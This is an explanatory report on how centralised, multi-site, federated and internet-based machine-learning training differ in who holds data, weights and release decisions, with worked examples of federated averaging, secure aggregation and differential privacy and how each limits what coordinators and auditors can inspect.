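# Centralised and distributed machine learning: control, auditing and oversight when many parties train one model

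## Centralised and distributed training, and what oversight requires

In centralised training, one organisation holds the data, the machines and the resulting machine-learning model, usually at one site. Distributed training spreads the work over separate sites or parties. A company may link several of its data centres, hospitals may train a shared model without pooling their patients' records, and strangers may lend computing power over the internet. The choice affects cost and privacy, and determines who can inspect the model, repair it or switch it off.

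### How training works

A machine-learning model is a mathematical formula with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. A language model uses its weights to compute, from a given text, a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Before training, the weights are random and the predictions are useless. Nearly everything the model can do depends on the values set by training, so anyone with a full copy of the weights can run or alter the model without help from the people who trained it.

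The training data supplies examples. In one training step, a machine takes a small batch of examples, computes the model's predictions, and measures how wrong they are with a single number, the loss. Calculus then gives the slope of the loss for every weight: how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight moved a little. The full list of slopes is the gradient. The machine moves each weight a short distance against its slope:

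new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that the developer picks. The resulting change to the weights is called an update. Practical methods refine this rule, mostly by taking earlier gradients into account, but a training run is essentially this step repeated many thousands of times.

Training a large model on a single chip would take far too long. Meta used 16,384 GPUs (the type of chip that does most AI training) for the largest version of Llama 3. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) cite this figure in *Agora*, where they describe their own system for training over the internet. The simplest way to share the work is data parallelism. Every GPU holds a full copy of the model and works on different data, as Argonne National Laboratory (2026) explains in a training lecture.

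The copies then have to stay the same, which takes constant communication. Suppose a model has one weight, with value 2.0, and the learning rate is 0.1. Machine A's batch gives a gradient of 4, and machine B's batch, of equal size, gives a gradient of 1. If the machines average the two, they get 2.5 and both copies move to 1.75, the same step one machine would have taken on both batches together. If they exchange nothing, A's copy moves to 1.6 and B's to 1.9. Each machine then computes its next gradient from a different starting point, and the copies can drift further apart with every step. This produces two models, each trained on half the data, with no guarantee that an average of them would work. Machines in large data centres therefore normally exchange gradients at every step.

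That exchange involves a lot of data, because a gradient has as many entries as the model has weights. Avraham and colleagues put it at tens of gigabytes for a model with billions of weights, and the usual averaging method sends about twice that amount over each participant's link. One exchange would take tens of minutes on a home connection, whereas a whole training step in a data centre takes less than a second. Because the chips work in lockstep, one failed chip can also stall all the others. The Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. An owner with spare machines of the same type can swap one in and resume from the last saved copy of the model, which is much harder when the machines belong to strangers.

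Even modest distances between data centres can cause delays. SpaceX, which by then owned the AI company xAI, had delays connecting its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis to two campuses more than ten miles away, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). Ageing network equipment and a mixture of chip generations contributed, so the episode is weak evidence of how much delay distance alone causes. Newer methods let each copy of the model train alone for many steps between exchanges, which has made training over ordinary internet links practical.

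Some models are too large for every machine to hold a copy. Developers then divide the weights as well as the data, for instance by placing successive layers on different machines, which pass intermediate results along. This affects control because each machine holds only part of the model.

### Five arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, one developer trains a model at one site. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) announced a language model that the company had trained on Colossus, a Tennessee data centre that opened with 100,000 Nvidia chips, according to Fortune (2024). The developer does not have to own the building or the chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists a second Memphis site whose chips belong to SpaceXAI but also serve Anthropic and the coding-tool company Cursor. The owner of such a site can cut off a customer's training run even if it had no say in the run's data or design.

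A single developer may also train a model across several sites. *Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, 2025) reports that Google spread data-parallel training over groups of 8,960 chips in multiple data centres, keeping the copies of the model in step throughout. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a method with looser synchronisation, which Google used to train a 12-billion-weight model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In both cases, one company made the decisions even though the machines were far apart.

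Federated learning moves the training to the data. Participating groups send the algorithm to each institution and share only model updates, never patient records, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Federated Learning*. The Cancer AI Alliance, a group of American cancer centres, works this way. Each centre connects to what the alliance calls a centralised orchestration component, receives a model, and trains it behind its own firewall. The system then merges the centres' adjusted settings (the most common method is a weighted average) and returns the merged model to each centre for another round, according to Fred Hutch's *Sharing AI insights without sharing patient data* (2025). By March 2026 the alliance was testing eight projects on de-identified data from four centres, according to Fred Hutch (2026). An earlier and much larger effort, described in *Federated learning enables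 big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, used data from 71 sites across six continents to find the boundaries of brain tumours on scans. The University of Pennsylvania led that federation, according to *OpenFL*, an account of the software behind it, and the collaborators released the merged model for others to use.

Internet training pools computing power rather than private data. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes how the start-up Prime Intellect combined machines from 30 approved providers to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-weight language model. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports a permissionless run, meaning that anyone with suitable hardware could join without approval. A validator, a party that scores contributions, chose which updates counted.

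The table shows who controls what in each arrangement. The aggregation rule combines updates from different machines or participants into one change to the shared model.

| Arrangement and example | Who holds the data | Who runs the computation | Who holds the weights | Who sets the aggregation rule | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer, one site (Grok 3) | xAI | xAI | xAI | xAI | xAI |
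| One developer, several sites (Gemini 2.5) | Google | Google, in several data centres | Google | Google | Google |
| Federated learning (Cancer AI Alliance) | Each cancer centre keeps its own records | Each centre, on its own data | The shared platform and every centre taking part | The alliance, through its central platform | The partners, under whatever agreement they have made |
| Internet training, approved participants (INTELLECT-1) | Nobody exclusively: public datasets, selected by the project team | 30 approved providers | Every participating node; the public after release | Prime Intellect | Prime Intellect, which published the weights |
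| Permissionless internet training (Covenant-72B) | Nobody exclusively: public datasets, which the project team hosted in prepared form | Anyone with the required hardware | Every participant; the public after release | The project team writes the rule; a validator applies it | The project team, which published the weights under an Apache licence |

Further down the table, data or computation passes to other parties well before the power to write the rules does. Even in the permissionless run, a small team picked the data and designed the scoring. The two kinds of multi-party training also create different blind spots. A hospital federation knows its members but cannot look at their records, while the Covenant team knew exactly which text it had supplied but had to deal with unvetted participants.

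The entry in the weights column can also change. Avraham and colleagues carried out a permissionless run for the company Pluralis in which each contributor's machine held only one stage of the model. They state that no single party ever possesses the full weights. However, Pluralis hosted the services that admitted participants, monitored the run and saved its checkpoints (copies of the model's state during training), so the claim is better supported for the contributors than for the company.

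### "Distributed" and "decentralised"

Writers on this subject use "distributed" and "decentralized" in different ways. Engineers call any training on several chips distributed, even if the chips are all in one room. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay critical of laws that apply above a set amount of computation, uses "distributed" in that sense and so uses "decentralized" for one developer working across several data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* likewise applies "decentralized" to a single large run spread over dozens of sites. The survey *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025) uses the word more broadly, classing Meta's Llama 3 as "organizational" decentralisation and INTELLECT-1 as "community-driven" decentralisation.

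In July 2025, Kryś, Sharma and Egan proposed a clearer distinction for policymakers in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*. They use "distributed" for training that a central entity coordinates across physically distant pools of computing. "Decentralised" training uses computing that a community provides and has no central coordinator. The distinction matters in practice because a regulator with a question about a distributed training run, such as Gemini's, knows which company to contact.

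The definition of "decentralised" describes a goal more than any existing system. Kryś and colleagues acknowledge that no training protocol is yet fully decentralised. Their example is INTELLECT-1, but its machines had to send a signal to a master record every two seconds, and the project team chose the data mix and the training schedule. In the slides for their talk, Kryś, Sharma and Egan wrote "to be achieved" beside the absence of a central coordinator. Federated learning is also hard to classify under this definition, because independent hospitals contribute to the model while a central platform coordinates them.

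In this report, "distributed training" means any training spread over separate sites or separate parties. In multi-site training, one organisation trains one model across several data centres that it controls or rents. In multi-party training, independent participants train one model together; the two main forms are federated learning and internet training. The coordinator is the party that sets the task, combines the updates and usually releases the model. The term "decentralised" is used only when describing the views of people who use it.

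### What oversight requires

Oversight is the ability of accountable people to see what a system is and does, to correct it, and to stop it. It helps to treat checking as a separate ability, because people can see a record without knowing whether it is true.

To see how a model was made and how it behaves, an overseer needs access to the data, the code, the identities of the participants, the successive changes to the weights, and the finished model's responses. A developer can train a model across several sites without losing any of this access. In the Gemini 2.5 run, one program coordinated all the chips, and engineers could use it to follow training measurements across every data centre. In federated training among hospitals, the coordinator sees less because the records used to produce each update stay with the hospital that holds them.

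Checking means testing whether the facts are as reported. For example, checking a list of datasets requires comparing it with what the machines processed. The Gemini Team describes a form of checking under central control. Chips occasionally corrupt a calculation without any error message, so the system immediately repeated any step with suspicious measurements and compared the intermediate results device by device. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats exposed real hardware corruption, or roughly one step in 6,700 overall. Engineers could identify a faulty chip within minutes. Repeating a step requires the same data and starting weights, and the coordinator of a hospital federation does not have the data.

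Someone who finds a fault also needs a way to correct it. During training, a developer can discard recent steps and return to an earlier checkpoint; about 4.5% of the steps computed for Gemini 2.5 were repeats or returns of this kind. After training, a developer can remove an offending dataset and train again, or train the model further to change its behaviour. These corrections don't affect existing copies of the model unless someone replaces them.

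Stopping includes halting a training run and ending the use of a finished model. A coordinator can stop combining updates, but participants with full copies of the weights can continue training without it. Once the weights are public, no one can recall them. Kryś and colleagues point out that running a powerful open model at scale still takes specialised computing, most of it in centralised clusters, which gives authorities somewhere to intervene. They might have no obvious place to intervene in a true peer-to-peer network, where machines coordinate directly with one another.

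Distributed training can also make it harder to establish who is responsible for the resulting model. With a single developer, the public at least knows where to complain. When many parties train a model, a harm might come from a dataset, a participant's update, the aggregation rule or the decision to publish, and different people may have been in charge of each. A party may also be held responsible for something it cannot check. For example, a coordinator may have to vouch for a model trained on records it is not allowed to open.

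Having one of these abilities does not guarantee having the others. The INTELLECT-1 team published its training data, code and intermediate checkpoints, so outsiders can study how the model was made in unusual detail, but the team cannot take the model back. Google can correct Gemini 2.5 or withdraw it from its own services, but outsiders get only a broad description of its main training data (public web documents, code, images, audio and video). That description is too general for anyone to check a particular copyright or privacy complaint against it.

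A central developer therefore has all four abilities over a model it keeps to itself, but it may use them badly. It can skip a test to meet a release date, disregard an unwelcome result, or refuse access to outside auditors, who have no other copy of the data or weights to examine. Jaghouar and colleagues grant that centralisation makes coordination easier and training more efficient, but argue that it creates "significant points of control" and raises the risk of misuse. Prime Intellect has a commercial interest in that argument, but the concern is reasonable. Kryś and colleagues, who take no position on whether decentralising AI is good overall, also list reduced concentration of power among its possible benefits. If a hospital federation or an open network lacks an ability that Google has, the public loses protection only to the extent that Google would have used that ability, which outsiders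 often cannot find out.

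## Federated learning on data that stays with its owners

Federated learning suits problems where the model's developer cannot or should not collect the most useful records. Google researchers McMahan, Moore and colleagues introduced the method and its name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with phones in mind. What people type on a phone differs a lot from Wikipedia text, and it includes passwords and private messages. Hospitals have a related problem, since one hospital sees few patients with a rare tumour and is often not allowed to send their scans elsewhere.

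### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. The coordinator selects the participants for the round and sends them the current weights. Each participant trains the model on its own records, usually for many steps, and returns the result. The coordinator averages the results and sends out the averaged weights to start the next round.

McMahan and colleagues called their averaging rule federated averaging:

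new weights = sum over participants k of (n_k / n) × w_k

Here w_k is the set of weights that participant k returns, n_k is the number of records it trained on, and n is the total number of records across participants. The same calculation applies to every weight in the model.

Suppose three hospitals hold 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 records. They start from the same model, and after local training one particular weight stands at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 respectively. The shared value is then:

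(0.1 × 0.2) + (0.3 × 0.4) + (0.6 × 0.5) = 0.02 + 0.12 + 0.30 = 0.44

The rule gives every record the same influence, so the hospitals have very different amounts of influence. The smallest hospital's own records gave a value of 0.2, but the shared value is more than twice as large. Without that hospital, the other two would have arrived at about 0.47, so its participation moved the result by less than 0.03. This weighting is reasonable if the three hospitals treat similar patients, because 6,000 records give a more reliable estimate than 1,000. But if the smallest hospital mainly treats children, for example, the shared model may suit its patients badly.

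Other weighting rules give small participants more influence. *Federated learning in cancer imaging* (Shi, Li and Cai, 2026) describes a kidney-cancer experiment in which researchers added a fairness term to the weighting. Accuracy at the institution with the least data rose from 75.3% to 83.5%. Average accuracy was 86.7%, compared with 82.1% for a standard federated method, so in this case the larger institutions did not lose accuracy on average.

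If each participant took only one step per round, using all its records, the average would match centralised training, as it does in data parallelism. Such frequent exchanges are impractical for phones that upload at 1 megabyte per second or less. In McMahan and colleagues' experiments, participants took many steps between exchanges, which cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. With this method, the result no longer matches centralised training exactly.

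Starting each round from the same weights also matters. McMahan and colleagues trained two small models to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images. Averaging their weights produced a bad model when the two had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same random weights, the averaged model had a lower loss on the full dataset than either model alone.

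### Phones and institutions

Engineers distinguish "cross-device" federated learning, on large numbers of personal devices, from "cross-silo" federated learning, among a few institutions. A phone holds little data and may drop out at any moment, so the coordinator samples a few thousand phones per round from a pool of millions and does not depend on any one of them. Hospitals or banks know who the other participants are, hold thousands of records each, and can usually take part in every round. Their lawyers and security staff must also agree before anything runs.

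### Google's phone keyboard

Gboard, Google's keyboard for phones, uses small language models to correct typing and suggest the next word. Nobody has to label the training data, because the word a user typed next is the right answer. In the original design, phones trained only while they were charging, on Wi-Fi and not in use, and they sent Google model updates but not the text. Federated learning is on by default, and users can turn it off, according to Google's *Learn how Gboard gets better*.

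Early results favoured training on phones. In *Federated learning for mobile keyboard prediction* (2018), a model trained on phones had better recall than one trained on Google's servers, meaning that its suggestions more often included the word the user wanted. In live tests described in *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), the federated model also beat a server-trained neural network and an older model based on counts of short word sequences. But the models were trained on different data, and the data on phones was of higher quality, so the gain may come more from the data than from the training method.

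By July 2025, every production Gboard language model trained on user data used federated learning with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit what a model can reveal about any one person. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that adapting small models to how people type on phones improved key production measures by 3% to 13%.

Phones were selected less evenly than random sampling might suggest. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a Japanese-language model that Google trained over 38 days, in 3,000 rounds of 6,500 phones each. Of the 35.5 million phones available at some point, only 8.5 million (24%) contributed. Another 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received one but never finished it. Phones that were available often, or when few others were, had a better chance of selection, so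 the model learned disproportionately from their owners.

Google has since changed the design so that phones encrypt the training data itself and upload it to secure server hardware, which can decrypt the data only for programs Google has published in advance. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads for the Japanese model in about six days and used all of them. In a live test of an English model, with 3.5 million phones in each group, users typed about as fast and changed Gboard's suggestions about as often as with the existing model. Training took three weeks instead of two months, and the privacy budget, which caps what the model can reveal about a user, was a third as large.

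Typed text therefore leaves the phone in the new system, although in a form that Google's staff are not supposed to be able to read. Google still calls this federated learning. In 2024 its researchers proposed defining the term by people's control over their data instead of by where the computation happens. So far the system has trained only small models, with up to 10 million weights.

### A federation for brain-tumour scans

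The brain-tumour project led by the University of Pennsylvania is the largest hospital example. Its model marks the boundaries of glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, on MRI scans. According to *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, 49 of the project's 71 sites, with 5,493 patients, trained the model on their own machines. Six more, with 590 patients, took no part in training so that the team could test the model on data from unfamiliar hospitals. The other 16 had contributed 231 cases to a public dataset, which the team used to train the starting model.

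Every site prepared its scans with the same software and followed the same written instructions for outlining tumours. In each round, a site made one pass over its training data and sent its update to a server in Pennsylvania, which applied federated averaging. The team stopped after 73 rounds, having seen no meaningful change since round 42.

The researchers scored the model with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and the expert outline, divided by their combined size. A perfect match scores 1. The starting model averaged 0.66 on scans the sites had set aside for testing. Federated training improved the score by 33% for the tumour core, the part relevant to surgery, and by 16% for the whole tumour (the abstract gives 23%). At the six unfamiliar hospitals, the gains were 27% and 16%.

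Those gains are measured against a model trained on a small public dataset. For a harder comparison, each of the four largest sites trained its own model from the same public starting model, and the team averaged the four models' predictions. The federated model was not significantly better than this combination, which used only about a third of the data. An earlier federated model, trained on fewer than half as many cases, also did about as well as the final one. A large cancer centre may therefore gain little from such a federation, whereas a hospital with a few dozen cases has no comparable model of its own.

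Wider evidence comparing joint with single-site training is more favourable to joint training. Diniz, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing decentralized machine learning and AI clinical models*, reviewed 160 health studies containing 8,149 performance comparisons, most involving federated learning or related methods. Jointly trained models beat single-site models in 83% of the accuracy comparisons. Where the jointly trained model passed a threshold of 0.80 and the single-site model did not, the median gain was 7.6 to 27 percentage points, depending on the measure.

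Centralised training on pooled records did better still on accuracy and Dice scores, where it was ahead in 78% of comparisons. It was ahead in only 51% on a common measure of how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones. When both approaches scored above 0.80, the median difference was about 1 point. Garcia-Dias, Triay Bagur and colleagues (2026) argue in *Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP* that the comparison with a single hospital usually matters more, because laws or contracts often rule out pooling the records. This seems right where pooling is unavailable, but a federation that could lawfully pool its data should count the lost accuracy as a disadvantage.

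### How often projects reach use

Unlike the tumour federation, most published projects have not trained a model across real, separate sites. Shi and colleagues reviewed 68 studies of cancer imaging published between 2019 and August 2026, and only six (8.8%) had done so. The rest simulated a federation on machines in one place, dividing a dataset either artificially or by the hospital that had supplied each scan. A simulation can test an averaging rule, but it leaves out most of the practical problems, such as hospital firewalls and mismatched equipment. Only 12 of the 68 studies tested their model on data from an outside institution.

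Other reviews also found limited clinical use of federated learning. Nine of the 22 heart-disease studies in *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction* (2026) used real data from several sites, though such studies are still some way from use on patients. *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics* (2026), a review of 38 studies, concludes that the move from proof of concept to clinical practice remains limited. Garcia-Dias and colleagues cite a review of 107 health studies, of which ten reported a real-world deployment. They also warn against measuring adoption by the number of installations. The German network RACOON installed its software in all 38 of the country's university hospitals, but its published federated training used 582 scans from six of them.

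All these figures are counts of publications, so they exclude unpublished commercial systems. They may also overstate success, since a hospital can take part in a real training run and never use the resulting model. The share of medical projects that reach routine use is probably low, but nobody has measured it directly.

The obstacles are largely organisational. *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025) compares 21 interviews with people involved in federated projects against the 200 most-cited papers on the subject. The papers concentrate on technical problems such as communication and uneven data, while the interviewees talked more about organisational barriers, including low awareness and the need for suitable platforms. The tumour team also had to satisfy each hospital's security officers and answer a large volume of emails and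 calls.

Software is another weak point. Garcia-Dias and colleagues examined eight general-purpose federated learning packages and judged four to be no longer viable as open-source projects. One of the four is OpenFL, which the tumour federation used. OpenFL's developers now direct users to a rival package.

Some institutions with more money and engineers are going further. *From Pilots to Production* (2026) describes federated training of a large language model across three American nuclear-security laboratories and a separate project that fine-tuned a model across four Department of Energy supercomputers.

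### What uneven data does to training

Participants' records usually differ in kind as well as number. Hospitals have different scanners, patients and labelling habits, and phone users write in different dialects. As a result, each participant's training pulls the model in a different direction, and longer local training makes this worse.

Averaging locally trained models can miss the best result for the pooled data, even when the model has a single weight, w. Suppose hospitals A and B hold equal numbers of records. At A the loss is w², which is lowest when w is 0. At B it is 4(w − 1)², which is lowest when w is 1 and rises more steeply on either side. The best value for the pooled records would be 0.8, closer to B's because B's loss is steeper. If each hospital trains until its own loss is as low as possible, A returns 0, B returns 1, and the coordinator averages them to 0.5. Further rounds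 give the same result. Shorter local training would bring the result closer to 0.8 but would require more communication.

In practice, uneven data often does only modest damage. Shi and colleagues list one brain-scan experiment in which accuracy was 96.4% when the images were distributed evenly and 94.4% when they were not. Developers can limit the damage by penalising local weights that move far from the shared ones, or by letting each site keep a version of the model adapted to its own patients, although the second approach leaves several models to check instead of one.

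The cause of a problem is hard to find in federated learning. If the model does badly at one hospital, the reason might be unusual patients, an old scanner, wrong labels, a software fault or deliberate sabotage. The right response depends on the cause. For example, the coordinator may need to give a hospital's updates more weight in the average if its patients are unusual, but should give them none if its labels are wrong. A centralised developer would inspect the records to find out. The coordinator of a federation receives only updates and summary scores, because the hospitals joined on the understanding that their records would stay with them. If the federation uses secure aggregation, the coordinator sees only the sum of the updates and cannot examine any single hospital's update.

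The tumour federation had this problem with a hospital the researchers call Site 48, which had outlined tumours wrongly in some of its 46 cases. During training, the team could fix errors that visibly lowered the overall score, but it found Site 48's errors only afterwards, from the site's persistently low results. A small sample of scans that the site had shared contained similar errors. Because Site 48 had so few cases, it did no obvious harm to the shared model, but the researchers could not tell how much better the model would have been without the errors.

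Software faults can be just as hard to notice. Garcia-Dias and colleagues describe an error in image preparation that fed chest X-rays to a model sideways. Every performance measure fell, but no error message appeared. They now test the preparation code automatically whenever someone changes it. The tests catch known faults without anyone opening a patient's file, though they would not catch a radiologist's wrong label.

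### Control of the data and control of the model

A participant that keeps its records can refuse to let anyone train on them, but this gives it little say over what the model is for or how it turns out. In the tumour federation, the organisers defined the task, supplied the starting model and the labelling instructions, and decided which sites would train the model and which would be used to test it. They also chose the final version from several candidates and released it. The other hospitals influenced the model mainly through their scans.

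Phone users have even less influence. They can switch federated learning off, but Google decides what to train and when to put a new model into the keyboard. Google can also choose the starting model before any user's phone takes part, and that choice can make a large difference. Xu and Zhang found that initial training on artificial phone conversations, written by a larger language model, improved next-word accuracy by 22.8% compared with initial training on ordinary web text.

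Institutions have more bargaining power. FLIP, the platform that Garcia-Dias and colleagues built, lets each hospital decide project by project whether to take part, and the software will not send a job to a site that has refused. The hospital can also see whether a job will train a model or only test one. But the strength of this veto depends on who holds the permissions. In the team's demonstration, which used synthetic X-rays at one site in Britain and one in Thailand, approval still depended on roles at the central hub. A later release prevents the hub's administrators from approving a project on a hospital's behalf.

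A federation can also run without a permanent coordinator. In swarm learning, participants exchange updates directly and a different one can lead each round. Garcia-Dias and colleagues kept a central hub because it provides one place to record approvals and is easier for a small hospital to join. They accept that it gives one institution a privileged role and creates a single point of failure, and that a larger group of equal partners might choose differently. The hub helps an outside auditor because someone holds the records of the run, even if nobody there can vouch for the data. That gap also makes it harder to determine who is responsible under data-protection law.

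The coordinator has less control over release than over training, because in ordinary federated averaging the participants already hold recent copies of the weights. If a hospital disagrees with a decision to withhold the model, only an agreement among the partners can stop it from using or sharing its copy.

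## How privacy protection limits what can be inspected

Participants in federated learning keep their records, but the updates they send can reveal some of the contents. In a typical keyboard model, some weights belong to a single word, and training changes them only if the user typed that word. A coordinator could therefore identify recently typed words from a phone's update, as Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues pointed out in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016). The methods that prevent this also stop the coordinator from examining updates for good reasons, such as finding a faulty one.

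### What an update can reveal

Researchers have also reconstructed images from updates by searching for images that would produce the same update. How often this would work in practice is disputed. Many demonstrations assumed that a participant puts all its records into one batch, takes a single training step and sends the raw gradient, but in federated averaging participants usually take many steps before sending an update. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *SoK*, a review with its own experiments, that each extra step made reconstruction harder. They also found that the attacks worked only early in training, and that simple processing of the update, such as coarse rounding, defeated them.

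Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, reached a similar conclusion for models that classify images or find objects in them. They judged reconstruction improbable for modern designs, even when the update came from a single image. They assumed that the coordinator follows the agreed procedure and only studies what it receives, and that the attacker does not already have a model of what the participant's images look like.

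More recent evidence suggests the opposite. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) describes an attack that recovered 94% to 100% of the images in batches of up to 128, exactly and with their labels, from one update and without altering the model. It also recovered a complete batch of 64 rows from a table. The attack requires a single-step update and a network whose first layer connects every input value to every unit. Valadi and colleagues had excluded this family of methods, partly because it typically required a coordinator that altered the model.

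These findings are compatible because reconstruction is unlikely with a modern image model and many local steps, but realistic with a simple model and single-step updates. This is a problem for hospitals because the coordinator usually chooses both the model and the number of steps. Du and colleagues consider tampering easy to detect, but someone at the hospital has to look for it.

Uncertainty about the risk has already affected a project in which two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. Sweden's privacy regulator concluded that the weights each provider shared might contain sensitive information that another participant could reconstruct, and the pilot was not extended. Valadi and colleagues report that the Swedish authorities have since become more favourable to federated learning, provided that each project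 assesses its own risks.

### Adding up updates without seeing them

The coordinator needs only the total of the updates to compute their average. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that reveals only that total to the coordinator. Each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own.

Suppose participants A, B and C have updates of 5, 7 and 9. A and B agree on the mask 1, A and C on −2, and B and C on 4. In each pair, the participant earlier in the alphabet adds the mask.

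| Participant | True update | Masks applied | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +1 and −2 | 4 |
| B | 7 | −1 and +4 | 10 |
| C | 9 | +2 and −4 | 7 |
| Total | 21 | 0 | 21 |

The coordinator receives 4, 10 and 7. Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel and the total is still 21. A real update contains one number for every weight, and each number gets its own masks. The masks come from a large range, and sums that pass the top of the range start again from zero, like hours on a clock, so a masked number on its own reveals nothing about the true one. For a weighted average, each participant multiplies its update by its number of records, and the coordinator also adds up the masked record counts.

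Phones often lose their connection partway through. If C drops out after the participants have agreed on their masks, the coordinator receives 4 and 10, which add up to 14 instead of 12. The extra 2 comes from the masks that C would have cancelled. To prepare for this, each participant splits the secret behind its masks into shares and gives one to every other participant. A large enough group can rebuild the secret by combining shares, while a smaller group learns nothing about it. When C drops out, A and B supply their shares, and the coordinator uses them to work out C's masks and subtract the extra 2.

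This repair creates a new risk if C was only slow. The coordinator now knows C's pairwise masks, so when C's 7 arrives, the coordinator can remove them and read the true update, 9. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore had each participant add a private mask, also split into shares. If C's private mask is 6, C sends 13, and a coordinator that removes the pairwise masks gets 15, not 9. The other participants will release shares of C's pairwise masks or of its private mask, but never both, and the same rule applies to every participant.

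Recovering from dropouts in secure aggregation takes a lot of computation. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) reports tests of a prototype with 500 participants and 100,000 numbers in each update. The server took about 2 seconds when everyone finished, 62 seconds when 10% dropped out, and 143 seconds when 30% did. Participants also have to stay online for several rounds of messages, which has limited the method's use, according to *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026). *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes more than twenty Gboard models, only two of which used secure aggregation.

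The total can also reveal more than participants expect. If A and B share their updates with each other, they can subtract both from the total of 21 and learn C's. A dishonest coordinator could also learn one participant's update by inventing the other participants. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes a round with one real user and many fake ones that all send zero, so the total is the real user's data.

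### Limiting what the result reveals

A trained model can also disclose something that only one person's data contained. Differential privacy limits this risk by making any given result nearly as likely without that person's data as with it. Usually, the system first caps the size of each participant's update, so that no participant can move the total very far. It then adds enough random noise to hide a change of that size.

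With a cap of 8, the updates 5, 7 and 9 become 5, 7 and 8, and their total falls from 21 to 20. If the noise happens to be +3, the published total is 23. Both steps reduce accuracy. A lower cap distorts more updates, while a higher cap requires more noise.

Two numbers describe the strength of the guarantee, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta). For any set of possible results:

probability with a person's data ≤ e^ε × probability without it + δ

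The same inequality holds with "with" and "without" swapped. Here e is about 2.72, and δ is a very small allowance for cases outside the main limit. When ε is 1, one person's data can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from δ. When ε is 10, the limit is about 22,000 times. Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024) calls the protection reasonable when ε is 10 and strong when it is 1. These are worst-case limits, and a real attacker may learn much less.

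The same account gives values for more than 30 Gboard models used in over 15 countries. Their δ was 10^-10, or one in ten billion, and their ε ranged from 0.994 to 13.69. At the upper end, the formula permits a factor of about 880,000, so the term "differentially private" covered guarantees of very different strength within one product.

Google has since strengthened some of these guarantees. Daly and colleagues use a related measure called zCDP, for which lower values also mean stronger privacy. The English model they tested in live use had a value of 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the model already in use. A standard conversion gives an ε of at most about 4.7 for the new model and 8.3 for the old one, if δ is again 10^-10. Much of the gain came from using each phone less often, because each extra round it joins can reveal a little more about its owner. Over 5,000 rounds, no phone took part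 more than three times in the new system, compared with up to eight in the old one. The old system would have needed nearly twice as much noise to give the same guarantee.

The loss of accuracy depends heavily on the number of participants. Noise with a typical size of 8 shifts an average over three hospitals by about 2.7, which would obscure the updates in the example. The same noise shifts an average over the 6,500 phones in a Gboard round by about 0.001. This helps explain why Google could strengthen the privacy guarantee without a measurable loss in typing speed. A federation of a few hospitals would find it much harder to hide a whole hospital's contribution, but it could aim to protect individual patients instead.

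If the coordinator adds the noise, participants have to trust it with their original updates. Participants could instead each add noise before sending their updates, but the total would then include noise from thousands of them. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) calls this impractical at present for protecting all of each user's data across large numbers of phones.

### What the coordinator can no longer check

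Suppose a software fault makes participant B send 70 instead of 7. Without secure aggregation, the coordinator sees 5, 70 and 9 and can ask B what went wrong. With secure aggregation, the coordinator sees three meaningless numbers and a total of 84, so it knows there is a problem but not which participant caused it. If B sends 14 instead, the total is 28, which could be the total of an ordinary round.

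Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledged in their 2017 paper that their protocol does not check whether an update is sensible. The coordinator can discard an obviously wrong total and repeat the round with other participants, but a participant that doubled its values would be hard to catch. A hospital with mislabelled scans or a saboteur would also be hard to catch.

The coordinator could look for the source of the fault by computing the total with and without B, but the difference between those totals is B's update, which secure aggregation is meant to hide. Finding a fault in an individual update is therefore nearly the same as exposing the data. A federation can still ask each site for separate test scores, which is how the brain-tumour team noticed Site 48, but the coordinator has to rely on each site to report them accurately.

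With differential privacy, a coordinator that adds the noise itself can inspect each update first. But if the privacy guarantee is strong, an outside auditor who has only the finished model cannot reliably tell whether it learned from a particular person's data. Someone who complains that a company trained on their messages without permission would therefore need evidence from the company's records.

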